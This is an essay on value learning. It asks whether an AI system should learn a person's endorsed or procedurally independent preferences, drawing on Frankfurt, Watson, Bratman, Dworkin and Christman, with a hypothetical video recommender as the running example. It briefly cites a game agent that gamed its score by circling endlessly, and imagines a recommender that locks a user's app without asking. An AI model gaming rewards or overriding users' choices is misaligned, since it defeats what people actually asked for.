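# Second-order endorsement and procedural independence as tests of which preferences an AI system should learn

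## Which of a person's preferences should an AI system learn?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want or value from evidence about them and then act on what they infer. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to get AI systems to pursue aims that people would accept. Nobody knows how to write human values down as a program, so researchers turned to machine learning, as programmers commonly do when they cannot spell out a task. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase a word like "happiness" in other abstract words, let alone in terms a computer could execute.

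A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether she states it or shows it in her behaviour. Preferences can conflict, even within one person. Many smokers want the next cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. The wish to be rid of a desire does not always originate with the person, since advertisers, parents and churches all influence what people would like to want. A system that serves "what people want" will follow some rule in such cases, even if its designers never thought about one. Philosophers of autonomy, who study what it takes for a person to govern herself, have developed two tests that could supply the rule. The first is whether the person approves, on reflection, of having the desire. The second is whether she came to approve of it free of influences, such as manipulation, that would make the approval not really her own.

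### How a system learns what someone wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that this behaviour would collect effectively. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a cooperative variant, in which the person and the system both know that the system is trying to learn the person's objective and serve it.

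Learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of the system's own outputs. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. They then adjust the system until its answers score well with that second model. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) also lists direct preference optimisation, which trains the system directly on the comparisons.

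With either method, designers still have to decide what the evidence shows. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. A behaviour is optimal for a reward function if no other behaviour would collect more reward on average, and every behaviour is optimal for a great many reward functions, including any that rewards everything equally. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suspects that nobody can avoid it without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. A related difficulty arises in a test case from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which involves choosing routes in a setting modelled on Shanghai's road network. The values a driver might be serving are correlated there, which makes it harder to infer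 from her routes which values she cares about.

Better data would not solve the remaining problems, even if it let a system recover exactly what someone's behaviour optimises. Gabriel argues that what people choose does not establish what anyone ought to help them get, since they could be mistaken. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar criticism of expected utility theory, the standard mathematics of rational choice, which covers how to satisfy preferences but not where they should come from.

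### Six possible targets

Mara, an invented user, scrolls through short videos for two hours a night, says she would rather read, and wishes she did not want to scroll. The app's recommender has to decide which video to show her next. Tonight she opens the app at ten and types "something funny", intending to watch ten minutes of comedy before she picks up her novel.

Gabriel, who wrote his paper at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. They apply to Mara roughly as follows.

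| Target | What the system does | Mara's recommender tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Plays funny videos until she closes the app |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by telling it | Plays ten minutes of comedy, then stops |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Fills two hours, as on every other night |
| Informed preferences | What she would want it to do if she were rational and informed | Stops early only if some fact she lacks would change her mind |
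| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Stops in time for a good night's sleep, whatever she says or does |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her lights or her society's | Leaves out videos that humiliate strangers, however much she enjoys them |

Few people defend literal obedience. Gabriel's examples of it are King Midas, who got precisely the golden touch he asked for, and an artificial agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to maximise its score by circling forever without finishing the race. Such cases are a reason to have a system follow people's intentions instead, which requires it to understand a good deal about language and the customs behind it. But intentions don't cover every choice. At ten past ten, Mara's intention no longer determines which video should come next, and the recommender needs something else to go on. Gabriel expects the same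 problem with any system that works too fast for people to direct it continuously. Intentions can also be foolish or cruel.

Revealed preferences don't run out in this way in familiar situations, where data on people's behaviour are already available, though there is little behaviour to learn from in emergencies and other rare events. Gabriel's main objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they put far too much weight on the next few minutes. They also have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. And people with few options may come to want less. A recommender that fills Mara's two hours treats the time she spends as if it showed that she approves of spending her evenings that way.

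The informed-preference target deals well with ignorance. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke, but on Gabriel's definition of informed preferences the answer is no, because he would not want to smoke if his beliefs were true. The target deals less well with bad aims. Gabriel cites David Hume for the view that a perfectly informed and instrumentally rational person, one who is good at choosing means to her ends, could still have any ends, including self-destructive ones.

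Aligning an AI system with a person's interests means aligning it with what is good for them. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core of well-being, such as health, security and education, than about which ends are rational. But he objects that an action, such as stealing, can be in a person's interest and still be wrong. He therefore favours values, or principles that combine several of the other targets, though this leaves the problem of whose principles to use.

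Mara's wish not to want to scroll is hard to place on this list. She has not typed it into the app, she did not mean it when she asked for something funny, and her behaviour hides it. Gabriel suggests that informed preferences may come closer to what people authentically want, but more information would not help here, because Mara already knows how long she scrolls and what she loses by it. One could call it irrational to act on a desire one wishes one did not have, but that would bring in the endorsement test under another name. A recommender that served her interests would give Mara what she wishes for only by coincidence, and it would also cut off a neighbour who scrolls for just as long and is happy about it.

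### Authenticity and procedural independence

Wanting to scroll is a first-order desire, a desire for something other than one's own desires. Wishing not to want to scroll is a second-order desire, a desire to have or not to have a first-order desire. Second-order endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of having a desire and being moved by it. Mara does not endorse her desire to scroll. If she endorses her preference for reading on reflection, it is a reflective preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) treats second-order identification as the core of the most influential accounts of authenticity. One of these is Harry Frankfurt's, which requires that the person want the desire to be the one that moves her to act.

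The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, added a condition about how the approval comes about. On his view, a person is autonomous only when he identifies with what motivates him and the process of identification meets certain procedural constraints. Christman (1988), in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of the field, quotes what Dworkin called his full formula, which excludes influences that make this process "in some way alien to the individual". Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, calls the first condition authenticity and the second procedural independence, and the two together make up autonomy.

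Mara's desire to read passes the authenticity test that her desire to scroll fails, but this doesn't show that it is procedurally independent. Suppose she began wanting to be a reader during a month in which the same app, paid by a bookseller, showed her video after video about how shallow people are who never open a book. She would endorse wanting to read as sincerely as before, so a designer who cares about procedural independence would have to find out whether the campaign gave her reasons or merely made her ashamed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes platforms that learn which emotional states increase engagement and tailor their persuasion to each user. It denies that satisfying a preference induced in this way serves a commitment the person has endorsed, with adequate information, and can revise.

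To use Dworkin's formula in value learning, we have to apply it to individual desires, since those are what a recommender must assess. Christman reports that Dworkin takes autonomy to be a "global" feature of whole persons or lives. Applying the formula to individual desires still seems legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous in general but unable to govern themselves where cigarettes are concerned. But this use goes further than Dworkin did, and someone could accept his account of an autonomous life while doubting that it applies to individual desires.

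### Three jobs for the tests

A designer who accepts both tests still has to decide where in the system to apply them. The tests could define which preferences the system should learn, filter the evidence it learns from, or limit what it may do to a person. Arguments about "endorsed preferences" in AI go wrong when the two sides have different uses in mind.

A design of Bostrom's, which Petersen describes, helps to keep them apart. The system holds a stock of candidate utility functions, each of which scores outcomes by how good they are. It gives each candidate a probability of being the correct one in the light of the evidence, and acts on the weighted average. With a restriction on actions added, the system picks the action $a$ that achieves

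$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_i P(U_i \text{ is correct} \mid D)\; U_i(a)$$

where $D$ is the evidence, $U_i$ is a candidate utility function and $A$ is the set of actions that the designer permits.

To fix the target, we have to decide what "correct" means in that formula. Suppose Mara's recommender has two candidate functions, a scrolling function that scores 1 for more videos and 0 for stopping, and another that does the reverse. Its evidence is ninety nights of scrolling and one remark, in the app's feedback form, that she would rather read. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the correct function is the one her behaviour reveals, the system might put a probability of 0.95 on the scrolling function, which gives more videos an expected score of 0.95 and stopping 0.05. If the correct function is instead the one that matches what she endorses wanting, the ninety nights are very weak evidence,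 because she would have scrolled whether or not she approved of it, and the remark is strong evidence. The system might then put a probability of 0.2 on the scrolling function given the same evidence, which gives stopping an expected score of 0.8 and more videos 0.2.

Filtering the evidence changes $D$ but not the target. A designer could still serve revealed preferences but discard the behaviour that the tests cast doubt on, such as the thirty nights when a notification lured Mara into the app. She could also discard statements, including the remark in the feedback form if the bookseller's campaign produced it. Gabriel notes that even informed preferences require "a corrective lens or filter" over the preferences we observe, and that an approach with such a filter is no longer strictly empirical. Filtering is a more modest job than fixing the target, since a mistake loses some data and not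 the whole objective. It may also achieve less. If Mara scrolled on all sixty remaining nights, a recommender that serves revealed preferences will keep playing videos.

Limiting what the system may do means removing actions from $A$, however well the system estimates Mara's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the tests in a similar way. They argue that alignment research should study how AI systems change people's preferences over time, and they want those changes to be ones that people endorse on reflection and that stay within limits meant to prevent manipulation. For example, a recommender designed to give Mara whatever she endorses could show her a month of videos praising scrolling and, if they worked, then fill her evenings with scrolling. Her new preference would pass the endorsement test but fail the test of procedural independence. A designer could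 also simply forbid the system from running such a campaign.

Christman's distinction between autonomy as a psychological condition and autonomy as a right against certain kinds of treatment is another reason to keep this job separate. He gives the example of parents who keep secretly buying their adolescent daughter's clothes and surprising her with them. They violate her autonomy by treating her as if she could not choose adequately for herself, even though they have not damaged her ability to reflect on her own tastes. It would not help much if they always guessed her taste correctly. Similarly, a recommender that locks the app at ten past ten and opens Mara's novel on the screen may be acting on exactly the preference she endorses. But if its designer used the two tests only to decide which preferences it should learn, nothing in the system counts against doing this without asking her.

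## Second-order endorsement, or wanting to have a desire

The designer of a recommender meant to serve what Mara endorses has to know what it means for her to endorse something. The usual starting point is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt wanted to explain what separates persons from other creatures that have desires. He thought the difference lay in how a person's desires are structured, not in how well she reasons.

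### Frankfurt's hierarchy

In this theory, someone can have a first-order desire to do something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that he wants it, and while wanting something else far more. So we can't predict what a person will do from a list of his first-order desires. We also need to know his will, which is Frankfurt's name for the effective desire, the one that moves him all the way to action or would do so if he acted. A person's will can differ from what he intends. Mara intends to stop watching videos at ten past ten, but if her desire for another video moves her to keep watching, that desire is her will.

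Frankfurt also needed a narrower notion than second-order desire, and he explains why with an example. A physician who treats narcotics addicts wants to crave the drug because he believes he would help them better if he knew what the craving is like. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he might prudently make sure that he couldn't. An assistant that heard him say "I want to want this drug" and ordered some wouldn't satisfy any desire he has.

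The physician lacks a second-order volition, a desire that a certain first-order desire be his will. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work must already want to concentrate on it, whereas the physician may not yet want the drug. Mara's case is like the working man's because she already wants to read, and she wants that desire to be the one she acts on at ten past ten.

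Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a wanton. His examples are animals and very young children, but he allows that adults can be more or less wanton too. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on.

### Three addicts with the same habit

Frankfurt imagines three men with the same physiological addiction, all of whom give in to the craving whenever it comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, the willing addict is delighted with it, and the wanton addict has no view about it. Suppose a value learner has only a record $D$ of when each man takes the drug. To compare two hypotheses about one of them, it would calculate

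$$\frac{P(\text{willing} \mid D)}{P(\text{unwilling} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{willing})}{P(D \mid \text{unwilling})} \times \frac{P(\text{willing})}{P(\text{unwilling})}$$

Because the craving is irresistible, a willing addict and an unwilling one would produce the same record. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the learner ends up with the odds it started with, however many days of data it has.

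If the learner somehow found out which man it was dealing with, it should draw different conclusions. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. Both desires are literally his, but Frankfurt thinks the volition makes sense of the addict's otherwise puzzling claim that the force moving him is not his own. The learner should conclude that his reflective preference is to refrain and treat his drug-taking as evidence of how strong the craving is. A system that serves what he endorses would help him find treatment rather than a supplier.

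The willing addict would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. His will is not free on Frankfurt's definition, since he would take the drug whether or not he endorsed the craving. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely, because the will he has is the will he wants. So a learner should not infer from the strength of a craving that the person disowns it. If endorsed preferences are the target, it should conclude that this man prefers to take the drug and would like help staying addicted. Many designers would refuse to build a system that helped him do so. They may well be right, but they would have to appeal to his interests or to doubts about how he came to endorse his addiction, and those doubts concern procedural independence.

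The wanton addict may want both to take the drug and to refrain, as the unwilling addict does, but he has no preference about which desire prevails. Frankfurt doesn't call him neutral, because that would suggest he finds the two desires equally acceptable. A learner that divides all its probability between "he endorses the craving" and "he rejects it" is wrong about him, because he does neither. It needs a third hypothesis, that he has no such preference, and if that hypothesis is true, the learner needs a basis other than endorsement for deciding what to do.

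Evidence beyond the drug-taking would help a little. A man who keeps enrolling in clinics is probably not a willing addict, but he could be a wanton who enrolls whenever his aversion to the drug happens to be stronger than his desire for it.

Frankfurt's later work makes this kind of gap less common. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes acceptance as the default condition, in which people consent to most of the desires they find in themselves, usually without noticing. A learner that followed this account could presume acceptance until it saw signs of rejection. However, the account also counts consent given in "weary resignation" as acceptance, and such consent is much weaker than approval on reflection. If Mara gave up hope of changing, she might accept her desire to scroll in this sense while still thinking it a pity that she had it.

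### Why stop at the second order?

A second-order volition is supposed to make one desire more truly a person's own than its rivals. But it is itself a desire, and people have mixed feelings about their second-order volitions too. Mara might want her desire to read to prevail and also wish she cared less about being a reader. If a second-order volition counts as hers only when a third-order desire backs it, the third-order desire would seem to need a fourth-order desire to back it, and so on. An AI system would then never identify the preference it was meant to serve.

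Frankfurt (1971) acknowledged that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit and that only common sense, and perhaps fatigue, keeps people from extending it. But he thought a decisive commitment could end it. If a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, then he has decided that no question at any higher order remains. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replied that this is arbitrary if a decisive commitment just means refusing to consider higher orders.

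*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) reports that Frankfurt conceded his earlier wording had been "terribly obscure". He then drew a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the sum and then check the check. He can reasonably stop once his results agree and he has no reason to expect another calculation to give a different one. In the same way, Frankfurt argued, a person can stop evaluating his desires when he finds no conflict and expects none.

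A learner could use this rule almost unchanged. It could ask Mara whether she wants to want to read, ask again after she has had a week to think, and stop when another question would probably not change her answer. But the comparison with sums is weaker than it looks. Getting the same total repeatedly is a good sign because a sum has a correct total. If Mara's attitudes keep agreeing, that shows they are stable, but Frankfurt needed to show that they are her own.

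Frankfurt next revised his account in *The Faintest Passion*. Kristinsson (2007) quotes this version in *Authenticity, Identity, and Fidelity to Self*. On this version, a person identifies with a desire when he has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of the person's whole mind in which he has no tendency to change its condition, rather than another desire or a decision. Frankfurt calls someone in this state wholehearted. Since satisfaction is not an attitude, nobody has to ask whether the person endorses it, so the regress does not start.

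People may lack any tendency to change for a bad reason, for example because they are exhausted or in despair. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak a standard and conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active in relation to their desires. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, Taylor attributes the failure to analysing identification in terms of a person's attitudes to his desires at all, and proposes an objective analysis instead. Frankfurt seems content to accept that people can be satisfied in this way, given what he later wrote about resignation.

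One could also try to stop the regress by looking at a person's past. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural views, such as Frankfurt's, with procedural ones, such as Dworkin's, as responses to the regress. Structural views concern how a person's attitudes are arranged now, and procedural views concern how they came about. In his lectures, Frankfurt maintains that what counts is a person's current effort to define and manage himself, not how he got into the situation he is trying to cope with.

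### Watson's alternative, and Bratman's

Even if the regress ends somewhere, the desire at the top has no obvious authority over the ones below. Watson points out that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person might be a wanton one level up, with several second-order desires but no concern about which of them wins.

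Suppose a learner estimates the strength of Mara's desire to scroll at 5, her desire to read at 3, and her wish not to want to scroll at 1. If it adds the last two together, scrolling wins by 5 to 4. To get Frankfurt's result, the learner would have to give the second-order desire more weight than its strength, and the fact that it is a desire about a desire does not explain why it deserves the extra weight.

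Watson's solution is to drop the hierarchy and distinguish desiring something from valuing it. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. Combined with her factual beliefs, they yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. In Watson's terms, her valuational system is the set of considerations behind these judgements, and her motivational system is the set that moves her to act. Unfree action is possible because the two systems can differ.

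On this view, people mostly begin by asking what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. They often come to value things they had never wanted before. Their second-order volitions follow from their judgements about what is worth doing. If Mara thinks that reading is the better way to spend her evening, her reasons for thinking so are also reasons to want to act on her desire to read.

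If Watson is right, a learner should ask Mara what she thinks is worth doing with her evening, rather than whether she wants to want to scroll. It should also choose carefully when to ask, because Watson observes that some desires influence a person's evaluations for as long as they last. In the middle of a binge, Mara may sincerely call another hour of videos time well spent, although she would have denied it at dinner and will do so again the next morning.

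Watson's examples also bear on how much weight an unendorsed desire should get. In one, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but he assigns no value to the injury, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. Frankfurt came to a similar view, that having a desire gives a person a problem and not a reason. A desire the person accepts gets some place in his priorities, however low, while one he rejects gets none.

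Watson contrasts a celibate, who thinks that sex has value but that celibacy has more, with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the celibate thinks he loses something of value by abstaining. A recommender would have to know which of them Mara resembles. If she thinks of comedy as a real pleasure that she overdoes, the system should count what she misses when it stops early. If she sees scrolling as nothing but a compulsion, it should count only the discomfort of an unsatisfied craving. Watson regards that discomfort as a reason to get rid of the craving by whatever means.

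Frankfurt could answer that valuing is the wrong thing to look for. In his 1971 essay he denied that second-order volitions must express a moral stance, and he allowed that people can form them capriciously. Kristinsson adds that, in one straightforward sense of the word, people can value things without caring about them deeply. Watson also needs to show that values have some authority of their own. He argues that a person can step back from some of her values only from the standpoint of others, and that if she stepped back from all of them she would have no standpoint left. This shows that she must have some values, but not that any particular value is hers in a way that an unwelcome desire is not.

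The philosopher Michael Bratman uses planning to explain the missing authority. Kristinsson summarises an account on which a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as a reason for action and is satisfied with that decision. Bratman also appeals to self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about what to count as a reason when deliberating. Mara's policy might be that after ten o'clock her wish for one more video doesn't count as a reason to watch it. A review of *Structures of Agency*, a collection of Bratman's essays, stresses that these ideas assume little about people, only that they can form intentions about their own deliberation.

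De Mello Ribeiro explains in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* that, on this view, these policies must be consistent, coherent and stable, and they coordinate a person's life over time. Mara borrows novels, joins a book club and goes to bed at a certain hour on the assumption that she will keep to her policy, whereas nothing in her life depends on her wanting another video. This offers an answer to Watson, because the policy gets its authority from its role in coordinating her life, even on nights when the feelings behind it are weak.

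De Mello Ribeiro objects that people can be autonomous without self-governing policies. This seems right, since someone who decides each evening what to do may still be autonomous. A learner could treat a policy as good evidence of endorsement, but it should not conclude that a person without one endorses nothing. It should also check that the policy is still in force, since Mara might have banned late videos during her exams and never thought about the ban again.

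### When endorsement favours the worse course

All three philosophers try to identify the attitudes that determine where a person stands. Those attitudes can be worse than the desires they oppose. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a white boy who has grown up among people who think slavery is right. He travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck believes he is wronging Jim's owner by helping Jim escape, and he decides to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways give him the chance, he can't do it. He lets them think there is smallpox on the raft, they leave, and he reproaches himself for his weakness.

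The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck does the right thing for the right reasons, though he does not recognise them as right. On her reading, he acts because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a fellow human being, not just because he is squeamish, and he deserves credit for that whatever he believes about property. If so, his conduct is more sensible than his considered judgement. A value learner that served the preferences Huck endorses would note that he wanted to protect Jim but wished he did not, and would help him keep his resolution to turn Jim in.

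It is fair to reply that Frankfurt's theory concerns which desires are a person's own, not which are good. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* makes the related point that Frankfurt's critics often overlook his aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. But this defence does not help a designer who chose endorsement because it seemed to give the system a reason to act. In Huck's case, what would happen to Jim is an obvious reason not to act, and having a desire that is entirely one's own does not entitle one to help enslave somebody.

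Another reply is that Huck is too torn to endorse anything. This is plausible by the standard of *The Faintest Passion*, since he is hardly satisfied with his resolution. But then endorsement gives no guidance to the learner, which should have concluded that it must not help to betray Jim.

Frankfurt's notion of volitional necessity might do better. As Kristinsson describes it, the notion applies when someone decides to do something, such as end a relationship with a person he loves, and discovers at the crucial moment that he cannot bring himself to do it. Frankfurt thought such limits belong to a person's essential nature, so Huck's failure to betray Jim would reveal what he most deeply cares about. Kristinsson is not persuaded, because being unable to change a trait does not show that someone would be a different person without it. In practice, a learner would also need some way to tell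 Huck apart from the unwilling addict, who likewise resolves to do something and finds that he can't.

Kristinsson's own examples involve less danger to other people. He imagines a thoroughgoing conformist who sees two films. The first makes him laugh and cry and gives him a new perspective on something he cares about. The second bores him. He is sure that his idols would react the other way round, so he hates his desire to see films like the first and wholeheartedly welcomes his feeble desire to see films like the second. A recommender that followed his endorsed preferences would recommend films he doesn't enjoy. Kristinsson concludes that acting on a wholehearted desire is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting authentically.

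He also describes a gay teenager who has grown up in entirely homophobic surroundings and sincerely comes to believe that his desires are evil and not really part of him. The more he reflects, the surer he becomes. Moving from Frankfurt's volitions to Watson's values would not help, because the teenager condemns his desires on the basis of his values. Blaming the social pressure behind those values would not fully explain the problem, because the conformist's endorsement seems just as poor a guide and his story includes no such pressure.

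This doesn't show that a system should favor feelings over reflection. The unwilling addict's craving is deep-seated too, and nobody thinks that is a reason for the system to satisfy it. Arpaly can say that Huck's feeling responds to something that matters, Jim's humanity, while the craving doesn't. That seems correct, but a system could apply this distinction only if it could already tell good reasons from bad ones, and the endorsement test was supposed to work without designers building in that ability.

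### Things that look like endorsement

People use "endorsed" for several different attitudes, which makes disputes about these cases harder to follow. Judging that something is good is different from endorsing a desire for it. Mara may think opera is a great art without wishing she wanted to go. The willing addict could agree that the drug is bad for him and still be glad that he craves it. A learner that treated "X is good" as a report of endorsement would misread both people's attitudes toward their own desires.

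An endorsed desire is also different from a long-term one. Wanting to be healthy at seventy is still a first-order desire, even though it is about the distant future. Some lasting desires are unwelcome, like those of Watson's man who blames the devil for his, and people often endorse passing ones. If Mara suddenly wants to dance at a friend's wedding, she may be happy to have the desire and act on it. So a designer can't find endorsed preferences just by looking for the ones that persist, or by making the system more patient.

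People can also believe that they endorse a desire when they don't. Frankfurt says people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as much as about their first-order ones. In Peeters's version of one of Frankfurt's examples, a student is jealous of a classmate's better grade and identifies with his own desire to compliment the classmate. He may mainly want other people, and himself, to think he is a good loser. Similarly, Mara might only like the idea of being someone who would rather read.

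Mara's conduct can't show directly what she endorses, but it is some evidence. Watson holds that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in the right circumstances, that would count against its being her value. Suppose the app offered a free setting that made the videos less tempting, and Mara turned it down every week for a year. The designer would have some reason to doubt what she wrote in the feedback form, but not a conclusive one, since she might want to overcome the habit without the app's help. How far to trust such reports in general is partly an experimental question.

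### Conflicting and missing endorsements

When a person clearly endorses one of two conflicting desires, a learner can use that endorsement to decide which to favour, even if she almost always acts on the other. It can also use her endorsements to identify desires behind her behaviour that should get no weight. But often she has no clear endorsement. Frankfurt warned that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires may have no second-order volition. Kristinsson thinks this is normal for people who worry about who they are. They worry because they are already torn, so telling them to follow the desires they endorse wholeheartedly is little help.

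Suppose Mara's sister sends her funny videos late at night. Mara wants to be someone who puts the phone away and reads, but she also wants to be someone who stays up laughing with her sister. A system built on Bostrom's formula could assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two corresponding utility functions. But those probabilities are meant to represent the system's uncertainty about which function is correct, and if correctness depends on what Mara endorses, neither function is correct yet. An accidental tap might then shift the weighted average enough for the recommender to choose between the two before Mara has.

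Resolving the conflict for her would not necessarily be kind. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue against treating wholeheartedness as an ideal because ambivalence is sometimes good for a person. Peeters reports the philosopher David Velleman's view that a patient of Freud's, who both loved and hated his father, became ill because he tried to disown the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends for ambivalence. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness and that a person can disown a desire without hiding it in this way. Even so, a system that helped people push away whatever they said they rejected could harm some of them.

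For most of her preferences, Mara has never considered whether she wants to have them. She drinks tea, for example, but has no opinion about wanting tea. If acceptance is the default, as Frankfurt came to think, the system can keep serving such preferences until she objects. If endorsement requires actual reflection, these preferences don't pass the test, and the test gives the system's designer no reason to fall back on her behaviour rather than her interests. The system could ask her whether she endorses them, but she might make up her mind only while answering, and then how the system asked would have helped produce her endorsement.

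## Procedural independence, or how the endorsement came about

Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over many years, and she is sure that long days in the office would ruin her way of life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth Ann's ranking of values and erase whatever competes with it. Soon afterwards, Beth stays late at the office to review a journal manuscript, which she would not have done before.

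Cyr retells this case, which comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann and Beth now want the same things and approve of wanting them. If a colleague asked Beth whether she was glad to care so much about her work, she would say yes and mean it. A value learner that served endorsed preferences would therefore treat the two women alike and find more manuscripts for both. Asking Beth about her third-order or fourth-order desires would not reveal the brainwashing, because the brainwashers could have changed those desires too. Hyun (1999) concludes in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination can reach every order.

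### Dworkin's condition

Beth passes the endorsement test but would fail Dworkin's 1981 condition on how approval comes about. Ahlin (2018), in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, quotes a later passage that names some of the influences Dworkin wanted to exclude: "hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion, subliminal influence, and so forth". Because this list is open-ended, it needs a principle. Vice quotes one from Dworkin's 1988 book, which is that some influences subvert people's reflective and critical faculties while others promote and improve them. Dworkin added that we must find a way of telling them apart that is not ad hoc.

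Procedural independence allows a person to decide to live as God, a priest or her community directs and still be autonomous, provided that she came to approve of living that way by an acceptable process. So Mara can let her book club choose every novel she reads without losing her procedural independence. Dworkin thought that a condition that ruled out such lives in principle would make loyalty, commitment and love incompatible with autonomy.

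By 1988 Dworkin had come to doubt that autonomy depends on what people actually identify with. Someone can identify with a desire on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, but he thought autonomy was a feature of a person's whole life. He also thought that brainwashing interferes with a person's ability to accept or reject her motives, rather than with her acceptance of any particular motive. He therefore redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and either identify with them or change them.

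Vice objects that someone could have this capacity, never use it, and still count as autonomous. The new definition also doesn't specify which preferences a value learner should learn. If Mara has the capacity, she can decide between scrolling and reading, but this gives the recommender no information about which she would choose. The definition is more useful for limiting what a system may do, because it gives a designer a reason to forbid actions that would damage Mara's ability to reflect. To specify which preferences the system should learn, the designer has to return to Dworkin's earlier formula and work out which influences it excludes.

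### Telling education from manipulation

Nobody's endorsements would be procedurally independent if that required having no outside causes. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the point that no one is self-made, although we constantly rely on the assumption that people's values are in some sense their own. Vice quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's observation that any self that helps to shape a newer one is already the product of outside influences and of an earlier, less fully formed self. Reflection also depends on outside influences. According to Feinberg, people can reason about their principles only from some fairly settled convictions, and children get their first convictions from other people.

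The condition therefore has to separate outside influences that help form a person's judgement from those that interfere with it, and the obvious ways to do this are circular. If the designer says that education improves reflection and manipulation damages it, she needs a standard of good reflection, and hers came from her own education. Mara's parents taught her to ask for evidence before she believed anything, while the neighbours taught their son to consult scripture and distrust his own cleverness, and each family thinks the other has spoiled its child's judgement.

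If the designer asked the children once they had grown up, both would probably approve of their upbringing, because each would judge it by standards that came from it. She could instead adopt Hyun's definition, on which authentic values have a causal history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. But to apply it, she would already have to know which influences count as manipulation.

Vice prefers to read the condition as a limit on which histories are acceptable rather than a description of a good one. On her reading, an influence permanently rules out autonomy only if it leaves the person unable ever to assess or change her values. This allows for autonomy in people who grow up with values that others forced on them and later make those values their own or reject them. She makes an exception for anyone whose entire set of values came from compulsion, because those values would guide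 any later review of them. The exception covers Beth. But small children also get their whole set of values from other people, and to show that the exception does not cover them, we would have to explain why raising a child is not a kind of compulsion.

### Christman's tests

John Christman tried to avoid the circle by letting the person's own reaction to the process decide. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

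1. she did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted it if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth did not know about the brainwashing, so she could not resist it. If she had noticed it at the time, she would have fought it, because she still had her old values. Her new devotion to philosophy therefore fails the first condition. A person who changes her mind during a good argument usually passes, because she is aware of what is happening and allows it. In these cases the test gives sensible results without a list of forbidden influences.

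It does less well when people resist something that turns out to be good for them. Mara may have fought her first reading lessons when she was five. Taken literally, the first condition then counts against her adult desire to read novels. Christman acknowledged a similar problem in his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). In a note, he imagines loving to play the piano but hating the techniques that his crotchety old teacher used on him. He also concedes there that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done. If Mara would have switched off the bookseller's videos on a day when she had a headache but not on the next day, the headache has no bearing on whether the desire is her own.

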